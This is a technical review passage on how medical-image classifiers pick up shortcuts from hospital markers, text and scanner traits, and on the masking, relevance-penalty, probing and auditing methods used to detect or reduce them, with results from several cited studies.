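The people who draw lung masks can outline the lungs differently for different image sources. Teixeira and colleagues noticed that existing masks for the Cohen images included the area where lung and heart overlap, while their segmentation network left it out. A segmentation network trained on both kinds of mask could learn to outline the lungs differently depending on the source, and a classifier could then recognise the source from the mask's shape alone.

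Scale causes a similar problem. Karki and colleagues gave all lungs the same size and position, because lung size and the patient's placement can vary with the hospital. But resizing changes the noise by an amount that depends on the original size. Suppose the lungs are 600 pixels high in one hospital's files and 1,800 in another's, and software shrinks both to 300. Each new pixel averages 4 old ones in the first case and 36 in the second. If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, averaging $n$ pixels divides it by $\sqrt{n}$, so it falls to a half at one hospital and a sixth at the other, and images that were equally noisy now differ by a factor of three.

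Segmentation also tends to fail on diseased lungs, because pneumonia or scarring can make the lung as pale as the chest wall. Karki and colleagues first used a public segmentation network trained on 385 images. It failed completely on 3% of their radiographs and left out diseased areas in many more. A replacement trained on 6,500 images, many of them from COVID-19 patients, failed on 0.06%.

How the software handles a failed segmentation can create a new shortcut. In the tuberculosis study, the software passed on the entire image. With the first segmentation network, this would have restored the text and borders for about one patient in 33, probably among those with the worst lungs. An unmasked image would then have been a sign of severe disease. Ben Ahmed and colleagues instead discarded images whose mask was blank or whose crop was suspiciously small. This avoids the cue but may leave a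 test set of patients who are easier to diagnose. Aslani and colleagues chose a segmentation model designed to fill in the missing parts of badly damaged lungs. This is probably better than either of the other approaches if the guessed outline is about right.

Even a perfect lung mask removes some diagnostic evidence, such as fluid around the lungs or a broken rib at the side of the chest. A generous margin keeps most of this evidence. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) defines a region by drawing a convex outline around both lungs and the heart, extending it downwards at the sides and widening it by 2.5% of the image size. In three public collections, this region contained on average 96.3% to 99.0% of the pixels that radiologists had marked as abnormal. These figures cover only radiographs with usable masks, though in the NIH collection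 98.8% of the masks passed the quality check. Such a region would remove most text in the corners and little diagnostic evidence, but it would keep the heart, the spine and every scanner trait.

A mask also can't make a network use the right part of the lung. Karki and colleagues divided the lungs into six zones and compared the masked network's heatmaps with the zones where radiologists had found abnormalities. The agreement, measured as an AUC, was 0.574, slightly above the 0.5 expected by chance. In the upper right lung it was 0.469, although tuberculosis typically affects the top of the lungs.

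They therefore gave the masked network a second task, which was to mark the diseased areas while it judged drug resistance. Training minimised a combined penalty:

$$L=\frac{L_1}{\sigma_1^2}+\frac{L_2}{\sigma_2^2}+\log\sigma_1+\log\sigma_2$$

$L_1$ penalizes wrong predictions about resistance, and $L_2$ penalizes marking the wrong areas. The network learns $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ along with its other weights. A larger $\sigma$ reduces the influence of the corresponding task, and the logarithms penalize large values of $\sigma$, which makes the network less likely to neglect either task.

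For networks trained on the larger set of patients, the second task lowered the cross-validation AUC from 0.79 to 0.77 and raised the Belarus AUC from 0.60 to 0.68. CheXDet showed the same pattern on far more test patients. In this version, a separate network marked the training images, so nobody had to mark them by hand. That network was trained on 336 tuberculosis images from a hospital in China, on which radiologists had outlined the lesions.

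## Training a network to ignore the background

A lung mask can fail on diseased lungs, and its outline can itself be a cue. Developers can avoid both problems by giving the classifier the whole radiograph and using masks only during training, to penalise the network for relying on pixels outside them. The total penalty then has two terms:

$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\sum_p\big(1-m(p)\big)\,R(p)^2$$

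$L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual penalty for a wrong diagnosis. As before, $m(p)$ is 1 if pixel $p$ lies inside the mask and 0 outside, so the sum covers only the background. $R(p)$ is the pixel's *relevance*, the amount of the network's output that an explanation method attributes to it. The weight $\lambda$ sets the penalty for background relevance relative to the penalty for a wrong diagnosis.

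The simplest choice for $R(p)$ is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter. Training then pushes the network to keep its output the same when the background changes. The finished network needs no mask, so a failed segmentation can't affect a new patient's score. But the penalty doesn't stop the network from using noise and contrast inside the lungs, which were enough to identify the country of most patients in the tuberculosis study.

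### A confounder built from two collections

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues tested several methods of this kind in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019). They trained networks to detect an enlarged heart in radiographs from PadChest and the NIH collection. In the training set, 90% of the sick patients came from PadChest and 90% of the healthy ones from NIH. The test set reversed these shares. The differences between the collections were natural, but the researchers created their association with the disease. A network that recognised only the collection would have an AUC of 0.9 on the training set and 0.1 on the test set, by the formula for a hospital-only model.

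The mask was a circle that left out the edges of the image, because the researchers had seen differences between the collections far from the lungs. They compared five ways of using it:

- *GradMask* penalises the gradient, outside the mask, of the difference between the scores for "sick" and "healthy".
- *Right for the Right Reasons* (RRR) penalises the gradient of $\log p+\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of disease. This equals $(1-2p)$ times the gradient of the log odds, so the penalty fades on images about which the network is unsure.
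- *ActDiff* makes a copy of each image with the background pixels shuffled, and penalises the distance between the network's internal descriptions of the image and the copy.
- An adversarial method trains a second network to tell those two descriptions apart, and trains the classifier to make that impossible.
- The simplest method trains an ordinary classifier on the shuffled copies and tests it on whole images.

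Another experiment used pneumonia images from the Radiological Society of North America. The planted association was between pneumonia and projection, again at 90% and again reversed in the test set. The masks were boxes around the pneumonia.

To measure whether a network attended to the right area, Viviano and colleagues selected the brightest pixels in each heatmap, taking the same number as the mask contained. They then divided the area shared by these pixels and the mask by the total area covered by either. This overlap is 1 if all the selected pixels lie inside the mask. The table gives averages over ten training runs, with the overlap calculated from gradient heatmaps.

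| Method | Heart, confounded: AUC | Overlap | Heart, not confounded: AUC | Pneumonia, confounded: AUC | Overlap | Pneumonia, not confounded: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.75 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
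| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Shuffled background | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.50 |

Models with more of their attention inside the mask did not reliably generalise better. On the heart images, GradMask and ActDiff improved both the AUC and the overlap between attention and mask, but training on shuffled backgrounds gave the highest AUC with slightly less overlap than standard training. On the pneumonia images, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 but reduced the overlap, while GradMask had the best overlap but did no better than guessing.

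In a toy dataset, networks that learned to ignore the background also generalised better. They had to tell images with one drawn cross from images with two, and a box in a bottom corner indicated the answer. The box had a fixed place, and nothing else about the images changed with it. In radiographs, differences between hospitals or projections alter pixels everywhere, including inside the mask, so a network can stop using the edges and still recognise the source. Viviano and colleagues conclude that the cause of poor generalisation may not always have a location in the image. They add that their samples were small and the shifts between training and test data were large.

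The gains on the heart images were also modest. The best method recovered 0.07 of the 0.23 that the standard network lost because of the confounder, and its results varied between runs (standard deviation 0.09). Even that gain may be optimistic, because the researchers chose their settings using validation images in which the association was already reversed, which a developer with data from only one source would not have.

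### Following relevance back through the layers

Gradients measure relevance poorly in a deep network because they are noisy and describe only the effect of very small changes. In *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024) replaced gradients with *layer-wise relevance propagation*, a method introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They call a classifier trained this way an ISNet.

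The calculation starts from the score for one class and works backwards. Suppose a unit $k$ in some layer computes $z_k=\sum_j w_{jk}a_j$ from its inputs $a_j$ and weights $w_{jk}$. Its relevance $R_k$ is then divided among the inputs according to how much each contributed:

$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{w_{jk}\,a_j}{z_k+\operatorname{sign}(z_k)\,\varepsilon}\,R_k$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$, set to 0.01, prevents division by zero and reduces noise. If one input contributed 3 to a unit and another contributed 1, the first receives about three-quarters of the unit's relevance and the second about one-quarter. Repeating this division down to the first layer gives every pixel a positive or negative share of the score.

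Bassi and colleagues combine the classification and heatmap losses as $L=(1-P)L_{\text{class}}+P\,L_{\text{heatmap}}$, where $P$ lies between 0 and 1. To compute the heatmap loss, they divide the size of the relevance at each background pixel by the average inside the lungs, so that shrinking the whole heatmap does not lower the penalty. They then pool the background values into one number $r$, giving extra weight to the largest so that a small bright marker affects the penalty. With their usual settings, the penalty simplifies to $\ln(1+r)$, which is zero when the background has no relevance. A further term keeps the relevance inside the lungs within a normal range.

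Training needs a separate heatmap for every class. If it checked only the COVID-19 heatmap, the network could use a marker to lower its scores for "pneumonia" and "normal". COVID-19 would then get the highest score, even though its heatmap showed no relevance on the marker.

Bassi and colleagues first tested the ISNet on planted confounders. They added a triangle, circle or square to the background of chest radiographs, depending on whether the label was COVID-19, pneumonia or normal. They then tested the networks with the same shapes, no shapes, and shapes that matched the wrong class. The other two tests used natural confounders. The classes in the COVID-19 training set came from different sources, and the tuberculosis set combined sick patients from TB Portals, which holds only tuberculosis cases, with healthy ones from CheXpert. Both tests used images from outside hospitals. All the networks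 below were built on DenseNet-121.

| Method | Planted shapes: F1 with same shapes | No shapes | Misleading shapes | COVID-19, outside AUC | Tuberculosis, outside AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.775 | 0.434 | 0.195 | 0.808 | 0.576 |
| Lung mask, then classifier | 0.618 | 0.619 | 0.618 | 0.833 | 0.667 |
| RRR | 0.464 | 0.458 | 0.426 | 0.775 | 0.728 |
| GAIN | 0.410 | 0.306 | 0.219 | 0.724 | 0.676 |
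| ISNet | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.952 | 0.809 |

The planted shapes had no measurable effect on the ISNet. That is strong evidence that the penalty can make a network ignore a visible object outside the lungs, at least when every training image has a usable mask.

The row for GAIN shows how a penalty on heatmaps can fail. GAIN penalises background relevance in a coarser kind of heatmap, made from the last feature maps. According to Bassi and colleagues, the network learned to produce heatmaps with a clean background while still using the background in its decisions. Such a penalty works only as well as the explanation method it relies on. This may partly explain why Viviano and colleagues, who penalised gradients and internal descriptions, found such a weak connection between attention and AUC.

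On the outside COVID-19 images, the standard network labelled 751 of the 1,665 patients without COVID-19 as having it. The ISNet mislabelled 7 of them, but it missed 249 of the 1,515 true cases, compared with 125 for the standard network. The standard network's errors resemble those of the networks in Maguolo and Nanni's experiment, which classified nearly any unfamiliar image as COVID-19.

Seven false alarms is very few, given how similar COVID-19 and other pneumonias can look on a radiograph. Contrast or noise inside the lungs may have helped the network, if it differed between the classes in the same way in the training and external images. The ISNet's penalty would not prevent the network from using such differences.

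For tuberculosis detection, the ISNet had a slightly lower F1 than the standard network on internal images (0.974 against more than 0.985) but a much higher AUC on external images. Like CheXDet's results on fractures, these results are what one would expect from a network that no longer relies on a shortcut.

The reason the ISNet beat the network that received only masked lungs is less clear, since neither responded to the planted shapes. Bassi and colleagues think the masked network used the outline of the lungs and the erased background as cues. When they tested that network on whole images, without the masking step, its F1 score on the outside COVID-19 images fell from 0.645 to 0.217. This drop supports the doubt about Sourget and colleagues' test of lungs-only networks on full NIH images.

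Making one heatmap per class is slow when there are many classes. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli, 2024) describes three versions that need only one or two heatmaps per image. One of them picks a class at random each time, choosing the highest-scoring class half the time. On the same outside COVID-19 images, the three versions had F1 scores of 0.715, 0.731 and 0.770, against 0.773 for the original ISNet and 0.546 for standard training. The advantage over standard training therefore holds when the method is changed, but this is not an independent replication because the data and two of the researchers are the same.

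### The L on a child's hand

Training with a lung mask penalises a network for using anything outside the lungs. When developers already know which object a network relies on, they can mask that object instead and penalise only its use. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) did this in *Reveal to Revise* for networks that estimate a child's age from a hand radiograph, using 12,611 images sorted into five age groups.

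The confounder was the lead L beside the hand, which occurred naturally in the radiographs. The dataset's images had been scaled to make all the hands about the same size, so the letter appears larger in images of smaller hands. For instance, an L 15 mm high is 15% as long as a 10 cm hand but 8% as long as an 18 cm one. A network can therefore estimate age from the letter's size without using the bones.

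Pahde and colleagues found this by looking at the image regions that most strongly activated individual features inside the network. A method that searches for unusual groups of heatmaps had missed it. They then fitted a linear classifier to the network's internal values to separate images with and without the L. Running relevance propagation backwards from that classifier located the letter in each image, so nobody had to draw the masks by hand.

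They corrected three networks, retraining only the final layers for ten passes through the data. One correction was a modified RRR penalty:

$$L_{\text{marker}}=\frac{|\nabla_x f(x)|\cdot M(x)}{\lVert\nabla_x f(x)\rVert\,\lVert M(x)\rVert}$$

$\nabla_x f(x)$ is the gradient of the predicted class's score, and $M(x)$ is 1 on the marker and 0 elsewhere. Dividing by the size of the gradient prevents the network from lowering the penalty by shrinking the gradient everywhere. Bassi and colleagues report that this happened with ordinary RRR on photographs of dogs.

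Another correction, a-ClArC, shifts the network's internal values for every training image in the direction that distinguishes images with an L from those without, so that the shift no longer helps to predict age. It does not penalize relevance. To test the corrections, Pahde and colleagues pasted L markers cut from other radiographs into the test images.

| Network | Correction | Relevance on the L | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, L pasted in |
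|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | None | 29.6% | 78.6% | 62.2% |
| | Modified RRR | 9.6% | 78.5% | 65.7% |
| ResNet-18 | None | 23.3% | 75.9% | 66.6% |
| | Modified RRR | 16.4% | 75.6% | 68.9% |
| | a-ClArC | 21.4% | 76.1% | 74.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | None | 35.1% | 78.1% | 73.6% |
| | Modified RRR | 24.0% | 78.0% | 74.3% |

The penalty cut the relevance on the marker by about two-thirds in VGG-16, but recovered only 3.5 of the 16.4 points of accuracy lost to the pasted letters. In ResNet-18, a-ClArC recovered most of the lost accuracy but left the relevance almost unchanged. As in Viviano and colleagues' experiments, the heatmap and the network's robustness did not improve together. Some of the lost accuracy may be impossible to recover, because a pasted letter can cover part of the hand.

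Pahde and colleagues also planted a confounder by writing "Clever Hans" on half the images of the youngest children. When they put the words on every test image, VGG-16's accuracy dropped to 13.6%, and modified RRR raised it to 58.5%. The natural marker reduced accuracy much less than the planted one, and correcting for it helped much less. A penalty may therefore help less on ordinary hospital images than results with planted marks suggest.

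### Learning from reports instead of labels

A radiologist's report contains much more detail than a yes-or-no label and rarely describes the lettering in the corner of the image. In *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, Palepu and Beam (2022) tested whether training a network on reports, without any mask or penalty, makes it rely less on such marks.

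The planted confounder was a different symbol for each of five findings, added to radiographs from MIMIC-CXR. In the training set, 90% of the images were marked. Nine in ten of the marked images carried the symbols of the findings present, and the rest carried the symbols of the findings absent. A given symbol thus appeared on 81% of the images with its finding and 9% of those without. By the formula for a hospital-only model, the symbol alone would give an AUC of (0.81 + 0.91)/2 = 0.86, far higher than the 0.638 that a network got from real side markers in the arm study.

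Palepu and Beam trained one ResNet-50 on labels and another to match each radiograph to its report, an approach known as CLIP. They used the second network to diagnose by comparing an image with the average of 50 reports that described only the finding in question. They then trained both networks further on unmarked CheXpert images, 1% of that collection's training data, and tested them on 234 others. The AUCs are averages over the five findings.

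| Network | Unmarked test images | Symbols on images with the finding | Symbols on images without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| Labels, then unmarked images | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
| Reports | 0.686 | 0.946 | 0.165 |
| Reports, then unmarked images | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |

The network trained on labels ranked almost every pair of images by the symbol and kept doing so after further training on unmarked images. Testing on unmarked images did not reveal this. The network's AUC on them was 0.872, slightly higher than the 0.866 of a network never trained on the symbols.

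Learning from reports did not prevent the shortcut. The network trained this way had an AUC of 0.165, far below chance, so it also relied on the symbols most of the time. This is expected, because a symbol that predicts a finding also helps to predict the report's text. The AUC improved clearly only after the further training, when it rose to 0.648.

Part of that rise may be due to a difference in the networks' final layers rather than to the reports. For the further training, Palepu and Beam gave the report-trained network a new final layer, while the other network kept its old one, whose weights already linked each symbol to a diagnosis. Replacing that layer in both networks would have made the comparison fairer.

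Natural confounders may be harder for report-trained networks to ignore than planted symbols. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) cites a finding that six CLIP-type models did better on chest radiographs with drains than on those without. Radiologists often mention a drain in the report, so detecting it helps a network that is trained to match images to reports.

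## Checking a trained model for reliance on the edges

None of these training methods guarantees that the trained network ignores the border, so developers still have to check. Because a test at another hospital can't identify the shortcut, researchers have also tried inspecting heatmaps, editing images, probing the network's internal features and auditing the data before training. Only editing the images directly measures how much a mark at the border changes a prediction.

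### Heatmaps and wrong predictions

Developers often display a heatmap beside each prediction, hoping that doctors will notice when the network has responded to the wrong part of the image. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* tested whether heatmaps reveal wrong predictions. The researchers trained two networks on the NIH collection: a DenseNet-121 and a *vision transformer*, which divides an image into patches and compares them with one another. They tested both on 21,834 other NIH radiographs, 720 from Stanford and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each combination of a radiograph and a finding counted as one decision, for a total of 303,768 decisions per network.

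The researchers used a score called *enrichment* to measure how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest:

$$E=\frac{\sum_{u\in R}L(u)\,\big/\,\sum_{u\in\Omega}L(u)}{|R|\,/\,|\Omega|}$$

$L(u)$ is the heatmap's value at pixel $u$, $\Omega$ is the whole image, and $R$ is a region around the lungs and heart with a small margin. The numerator is the share of the heatmap inside $R$, and the denominator is the share of the image that $R$ covers. An evenly spread heatmap has an enrichment of 1. If $R$ covers half the image and contains 80% of the heatmap, the enrichment is 1.6.

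For the DenseNet's positive predictions, median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every hospital, whether the predictions were right or wrong. Fewer than 3% had an enrichment below 1, so the network rarely appeared to concentrate on the border, though it could still have used it. In the example above, a fifth of the heatmap lies outside the chest region, and that fifth could easily include a side marker. The researchers also counted only evidence in favour of a finding, so a marker that lowered the score would not show up. As with the pneumonia maps, a bright spot over the lung may partly reflect something in the corner of the image.

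In the transformer's heatmaps, by contrast, median enrichment was between 0.98 and 1.21, and 21% to 51% of positive predictions fell below 1, as if the network often responded to the border. But two other explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, agreed fairly well with each other and hardly at all with these heatmaps, so the researchers regard the heatmaps as a poor explanation of this network. A developer who used only one method could have reached the wrong conclusion about the border.

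Between 47% and 66% of the networks' positive predictions were wrong, which gave the researchers many errors to look for. They calculated the chance that a correct positive prediction had a higher enrichment than a wrong one, and did the same for the network's confidence, the distance between its score and the threshold for a positive prediction. They also fitted an error detector at NIH, with and without enrichment, using two signs of confidence, this distance and the agreement between predictions on an image and its mirror image. These are the results for the DenseNet.

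| Hospital | AUC of enrichment for errors | AUC of confidence for errors | Change in the detector's AUC when enrichment is added |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |

Enrichment identified errors no better than chance at the two American hospitals. It was somewhat informative in Hanoi, but adding it to the detector did the most harm there. Among NIH predictions made with similar confidence, those with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more often wrong, so the detector learned to treat concentration as a sign of error, whereas in Hanoi such predictions were more often right. For both networks and all three sites, the confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than 0.011 from adding enrichment.

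Much of this reversal is probably due to differences in which findings the DenseNet reported at each hospital. Within individual findings, enrichment performed little better than chance at both NIH and Hanoi (median AUCs of 0.51 and 0.53). The same reversal appeared with LIME and SHAP, so the type of heatmap is unlikely to be the cause.

These heatmaps can also be expected to reveal little for a mathematical reason. As with the class activation maps in the arm study, the average of the map equals the network's score, apart from a constant, so a confident false alarm always has a strong heatmap. Only the location of the bright areas could add information, and they were usually in the chest for both false alarms and correct predictions.

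However, a network that recognises pneumonia by the word PORTABLE will often be right, and one that uses only the lungs can be wrong, so a wrong prediction is not a reliable sign of a shortcut. The experiment shows that a heatmap centred on the chest is no reason to trust an individual prediction. It does not establish whether average enrichment could reveal a model that relies heavily on the border.

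Such an average would be hard to compare between hospitals, because it depends on how tightly each frames the chest. If 90% of a heatmap falls inside the chest region, the enrichment is 1.8 when the region covers half the image and 1.29 when it covers 70%. A hospital with tighter collimation would get a lower score even if the network used the same features. This could partly explain why the DenseNet's heatmaps were less concentrated at Stanford than at NIH for five of six findings.

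### Changing the image

A more direct check is to change the suspected cue and measure the effect on the score, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the markers of two radiographs. Huang and colleagues edited a signal at the edge across a whole test set. Their classifier, DDxBasis, has six components for chest radiographs, and the score $\ell_k$ for finding $k$ is exactly the sum of their contributions $s_{jk}$ and a constant:

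$$\ell_k(x)=b_k+\sum_{j=1}^{6}s_{jk}(x)$$

Nothing is left over, so any shortcut the classifier uses must contribute to at least one component.

Huang and colleagues tested whether projection and film rotation, the two variables that some components tracked, affected the ranking of patients. They first paired sick patients from the group in which a finding was common with healthy patients from the group in which it was rare, so that a shortcut would help. They then paired sick patients from the group in which the finding was rare with healthy patients from the group in which it was common, so that the same shortcut would hurt. A classifier that used only projection would have an AUC of 1 on the first set of pairs and 0 on the second. One that ignored projection should do about equally well on both, if the disease is equally visible in the two groups.

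The AUCs were 0.881 and 0.656 for projection, a gap of 0.225, and 0.821 and 0.775 for rotation, a gap of 0.046. The bell-curve assumption from the arm study allows a rough comparison of these gaps with the effect of the disease. Let $d$ be the amount by which the disease raises the score, and $s$ the amount by which the other variable does, both in standard deviations. Then

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{helpful}}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d+s}{\sqrt{2}}\right),\qquad \text{AUC}_{\text{misleading}}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d-s}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

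For projection, $d$ is about 1.12 and $s$ about 0.55, so projection shifted the score about half as much as the disease did. For rotation, $s$ is only about 0.12, a tenth of the effect of the disease. (If bedside patients have more visible disease, part of the 0.55 is not a shortcut.)

Huang and colleagues then filled the dark corners of the films with the grey level of the film's border, which reduced the black corners from 4.6% to 0.2% of the film. If the classifier had used the black corners to recognise rotated films, the gap should have shrunk, but it went from 0.046 to 0.051, well within the uncertainty of the original measurement (0.030 to 0.062). The cause of the gap was probably elsewhere in the image.

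It is less clear that the classifier ignores rotation altogether. Huang and colleagues had decided in advance that a gap below 0.05 would not count as reliance. The gap was just under that limit before the edit and just over it afterward.

A negative result is more convincing if the method can find a shortcut that is known to exist. Huang and colleagues tested this on photographs of skin lesions. They drew a green dot on 90% of the melanomas in the training set and on 5% of the other lesions. When they moved the dot to the other lesions in the test set, accuracy fell by 25.1 percentage points. One component contained most of the dot's effect, and removing it recovered 19.9 points. With a smaller dot and a weaker association, accuracy fell by 11.5 points and removal recovered only 5.2. They did not plant a mark on the chest radiographs, so it is unknown how well the method would isolate a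 small letter in the corner.

They did not edit the chest images to find the source of the much larger projection gap either. Printed text is one possible source, since a network that Selby and colleagues trained on untouched radiographs became worse at recognising projection when the text was removed. Two networks trained without text stayed accurate. One was trained on images with black boxes over the text, and the other on images in which software had replaced the text with a plausible background, a method called *inpainting*.

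Editing can damage an image, so a fall in accuracy might come from the edit rather than the missing text. Selby and colleagues therefore also tested the networks on images that never had annotations and on images whose annotations had been cropped out by hand. Their software seems to have done little damage. It altered the lungs by mistake in 0.47% of images, usually because of jewellery or metal on clothing, and left some or all of the text in another 2.7%. In this study, the heatmaps agreed with the results of the editing tests, since those of the network trained on inpainted images overlapped least with the text.

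The same edit to the test images for DDxBasis would show how much of its projection gap depends on printed text.

Even careful editing of an image can fail to reveal a shortcut when two cues carry the same information. A network might recognise a portable scan by either the printed word or the shape of the dark frame, so removing only one would change its output little. Blacking out the lungs removes more cues at once, and matching the test set leaves the images intact, but neither method shows which cue the network uses.

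### Looking at the network's internal features

Developers can also test what information a network contains by training a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes the network's internal values as input, while keeping the network's weights fixed. If the probe can distinguish portable scans from other scans, those values contain information about whether a scan was portable.

The network may not use it, however. Suppose the last layer calculates the score $z=w\cdot h+b$ from the internal values $h$, and adding a side marker to the image changes those values by $\Delta$. The score then changes by

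$$w\cdot(h+\Delta)-w\cdot h=w\cdot\Delta$$

A probe can easily detect the marker if $\Delta$ is large, but the marker doesn't change the score if the weights $w$ on the values it alters are zero. In the New York hip study, features learned from everyday photographs were enough to identify the scanner almost perfectly, although the network's training had never required it to recognise X-ray machines.

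*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* examines MedCLIP, a model trained on chest radiographs and text, by attaching a probe after each of the 16 blocks of its ResNet-50 image network and another at the end. The probes predicted a disease rather than a marker or a scanner. The paper compares how far each probe's probability was from 0.5 across groups of patients, such as those with and without a chest drain.

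The researchers were looking for a pattern that Boland and colleagues had found with planted shortcuts. In that experiment, noise spread over the whole image affected a network's early layers, while a coloured square affected its later ones. On the NIH images, the probes for a collapsed lung gave uncertain predictions until block 13 and more confident ones after it, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the model used the drains. But the clearest separation was between patients with and without a collapsed lung, and a network that detected the disease properly in its later layers would produce that too. The drain labels were also unreliable. The researchers checked five images labelled as having no drain, and three of the five showed a drain.

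On PadChest, the probes for a collapsed lung became confident as early as block 3, which would be consistent with a shortcut based on scanner noise. The images came from two makes of scanner, Philips and Imaging Dynamics, but those from Imaging Dynamics also had an R in the corner. The researchers concluded that they could not tell from their curves whether the cue was spread over the image or confined to one spot.

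The study's counts and AUCs are better evidence that the scanner mattered. The table compares the final probes for the two PadChest findings, with the scanner-only AUC calculated using the formula for a hospital-only model.

| | Collapsed lung | Enlarged heart |
|---|---|---|
| Positive test images from Philips scanners | 78 of 82 | 957 of 1,866 |
| AUC from the scanner alone (calculated) | 0.73 | 0.51 |
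| AUC on Philips images | 0.801 | 0.893 |
| AUC on Imaging Dynamics images | 0.852 | 0.917 |
| AUC on all images | 0.875 | 0.905 |

For a collapsed lung, the AUC on all images is higher than the AUC on either scanner's images alone. The pneumonia network showed the same pattern when Zech and colleagues pooled images from two hospitals. By the same pair-counting, the probe must have ranked the positive image higher in about 94% to 99% of pairs with a Philips positive and an Imaging Dynamics negative, compared with 80% of pairs in which both images came from Philips. Enlarged hearts were about equally common on both scanners, and the overall AUC for them lies between the two single-scanner AUCs.

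The probe for a collapsed lung probably used something that differs between the scanners, although the patients might also differ if one machine served a sicker ward. The four positive images from Imaging Dynamics make up too few of the pairs to change this result much. Covering the R in the test images would show whether the border played a part.

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, found more specific evidence that a similar model, PubMedCLIP, relies on text. They combined 2,597 NIH radiographs with 535 from the Cohen collection and trained a COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP's features. Its accuracy, averaged over patients with and without COVID-19, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH image correctly but misclassified 40% of the COVID-negative images in the Cohen collection as positive.

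To find out why, Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP, an extension of layer-wise relevance propagation to pairs of images. It divides the model's similarity score for two images among pairs of features, one from each image. In two example pairs of COVID-19 radiographs, the similarity came from text-like annotations in both images. They conclude that the model's reliance on text made it hard to separate positive from negative patients in the Cohen collection.

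BiLRP is useful for finding possible confounding cues because it needs neither a list of them nor a record of where each image came from. But two examples can't establish how much the text affected the classifier, and Kauffmann and colleagues do not report removing it from the radiographs. The classifier may also have treated unfamiliar images as COVID-19, as the networks in Maguolo and Nanni's experiment did.

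Kauffmann and colleagues ran an editing test on photographs of trucks. BiLRP had shown that CLIP, the general-purpose model whose method PubMedCLIP follows, matched two garbage trucks by a logo in the corner of the picture. Adding the logo to every test image lowered the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP from 85.0% to 80.5%. Two models trained without text, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, had matched the same pictures by the truck itself. Text in a picture often helps to match it to a caption, so CLIP's training rewards attention to text.

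### Auditing the data before training

Developers can look for likely shortcuts before they train a classifier. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit called G-AUDIT, which calculates two quantities for each recorded attribute of the images, such as the scanner or the patient's age. An earlier version, *Data AUDIT* (2023), used the same two quantities and reliably identified nearly invisible marks that the researchers had planted in images.

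*Utility* measures how much an attribute $A$ reveals about the diagnosis $Y$:

$$I(A;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid A)$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the diagnosis, and $H(Y\mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. If a disease affects a share $q$ of patients, $H(Y)$ is $-q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)$ bits. *Detectability* measures how well a network can recognise the attribute from the image. Drenkow and colleagues train a network to predict the attribute and calculate $I(A;\hat{A})$, where $\hat{A}$ is the network's prediction. They also adjust both quantities for chance.

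An attribute is a likely shortcut only if both quantities are high. In the pneumonia study, both were high for the hospital. A network could identify the hospital almost perfectly, and at the published rates, knowing it removes 0.155 of the roughly 0.48 bits of uncertainty about pneumonia in the pooled NIH and Mount Sinai test set, or about a third. An audit would therefore have flagged the hospital. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished emergency patients from inpatients without error, but the department was nearly useless for predicting pneumonia, since knowing it removes only about 0.001 bits of uncertainty.

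Detectability can be misleading if the disease helps predict the attribute. A network trained to identify the hospital could detect pneumonia and predict Mount Sinai, where pneumonia was more common. Drenkow and colleagues avoid this by training separate networks on patients with and without the disease, so that the networks cannot rely on differences between sick and healthy patients. They do this only when the disease affects the image, as it does in a radiograph. When the label instead depends on the data, as in predicting a patient's death from blood tests, separating patients by outcome can create new associations.

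The method was tested on medical notes, intensive-care records and 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, but not on radiographs.

| Attribute | Utility for malignancy | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The original height and width of an image contain no information about a lesion, but they probably reveal the camera or the clinic. A network could recognise these dimensions even after the researchers had resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels. Padding or distortion could reveal the same information in a resized radiograph.

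The skin experiment also shows the limits of probes. A probe recovered the patient's sex from a trained skin-cancer classifier with an F1 score of 0.768, although sex barely helped predict malignancy.

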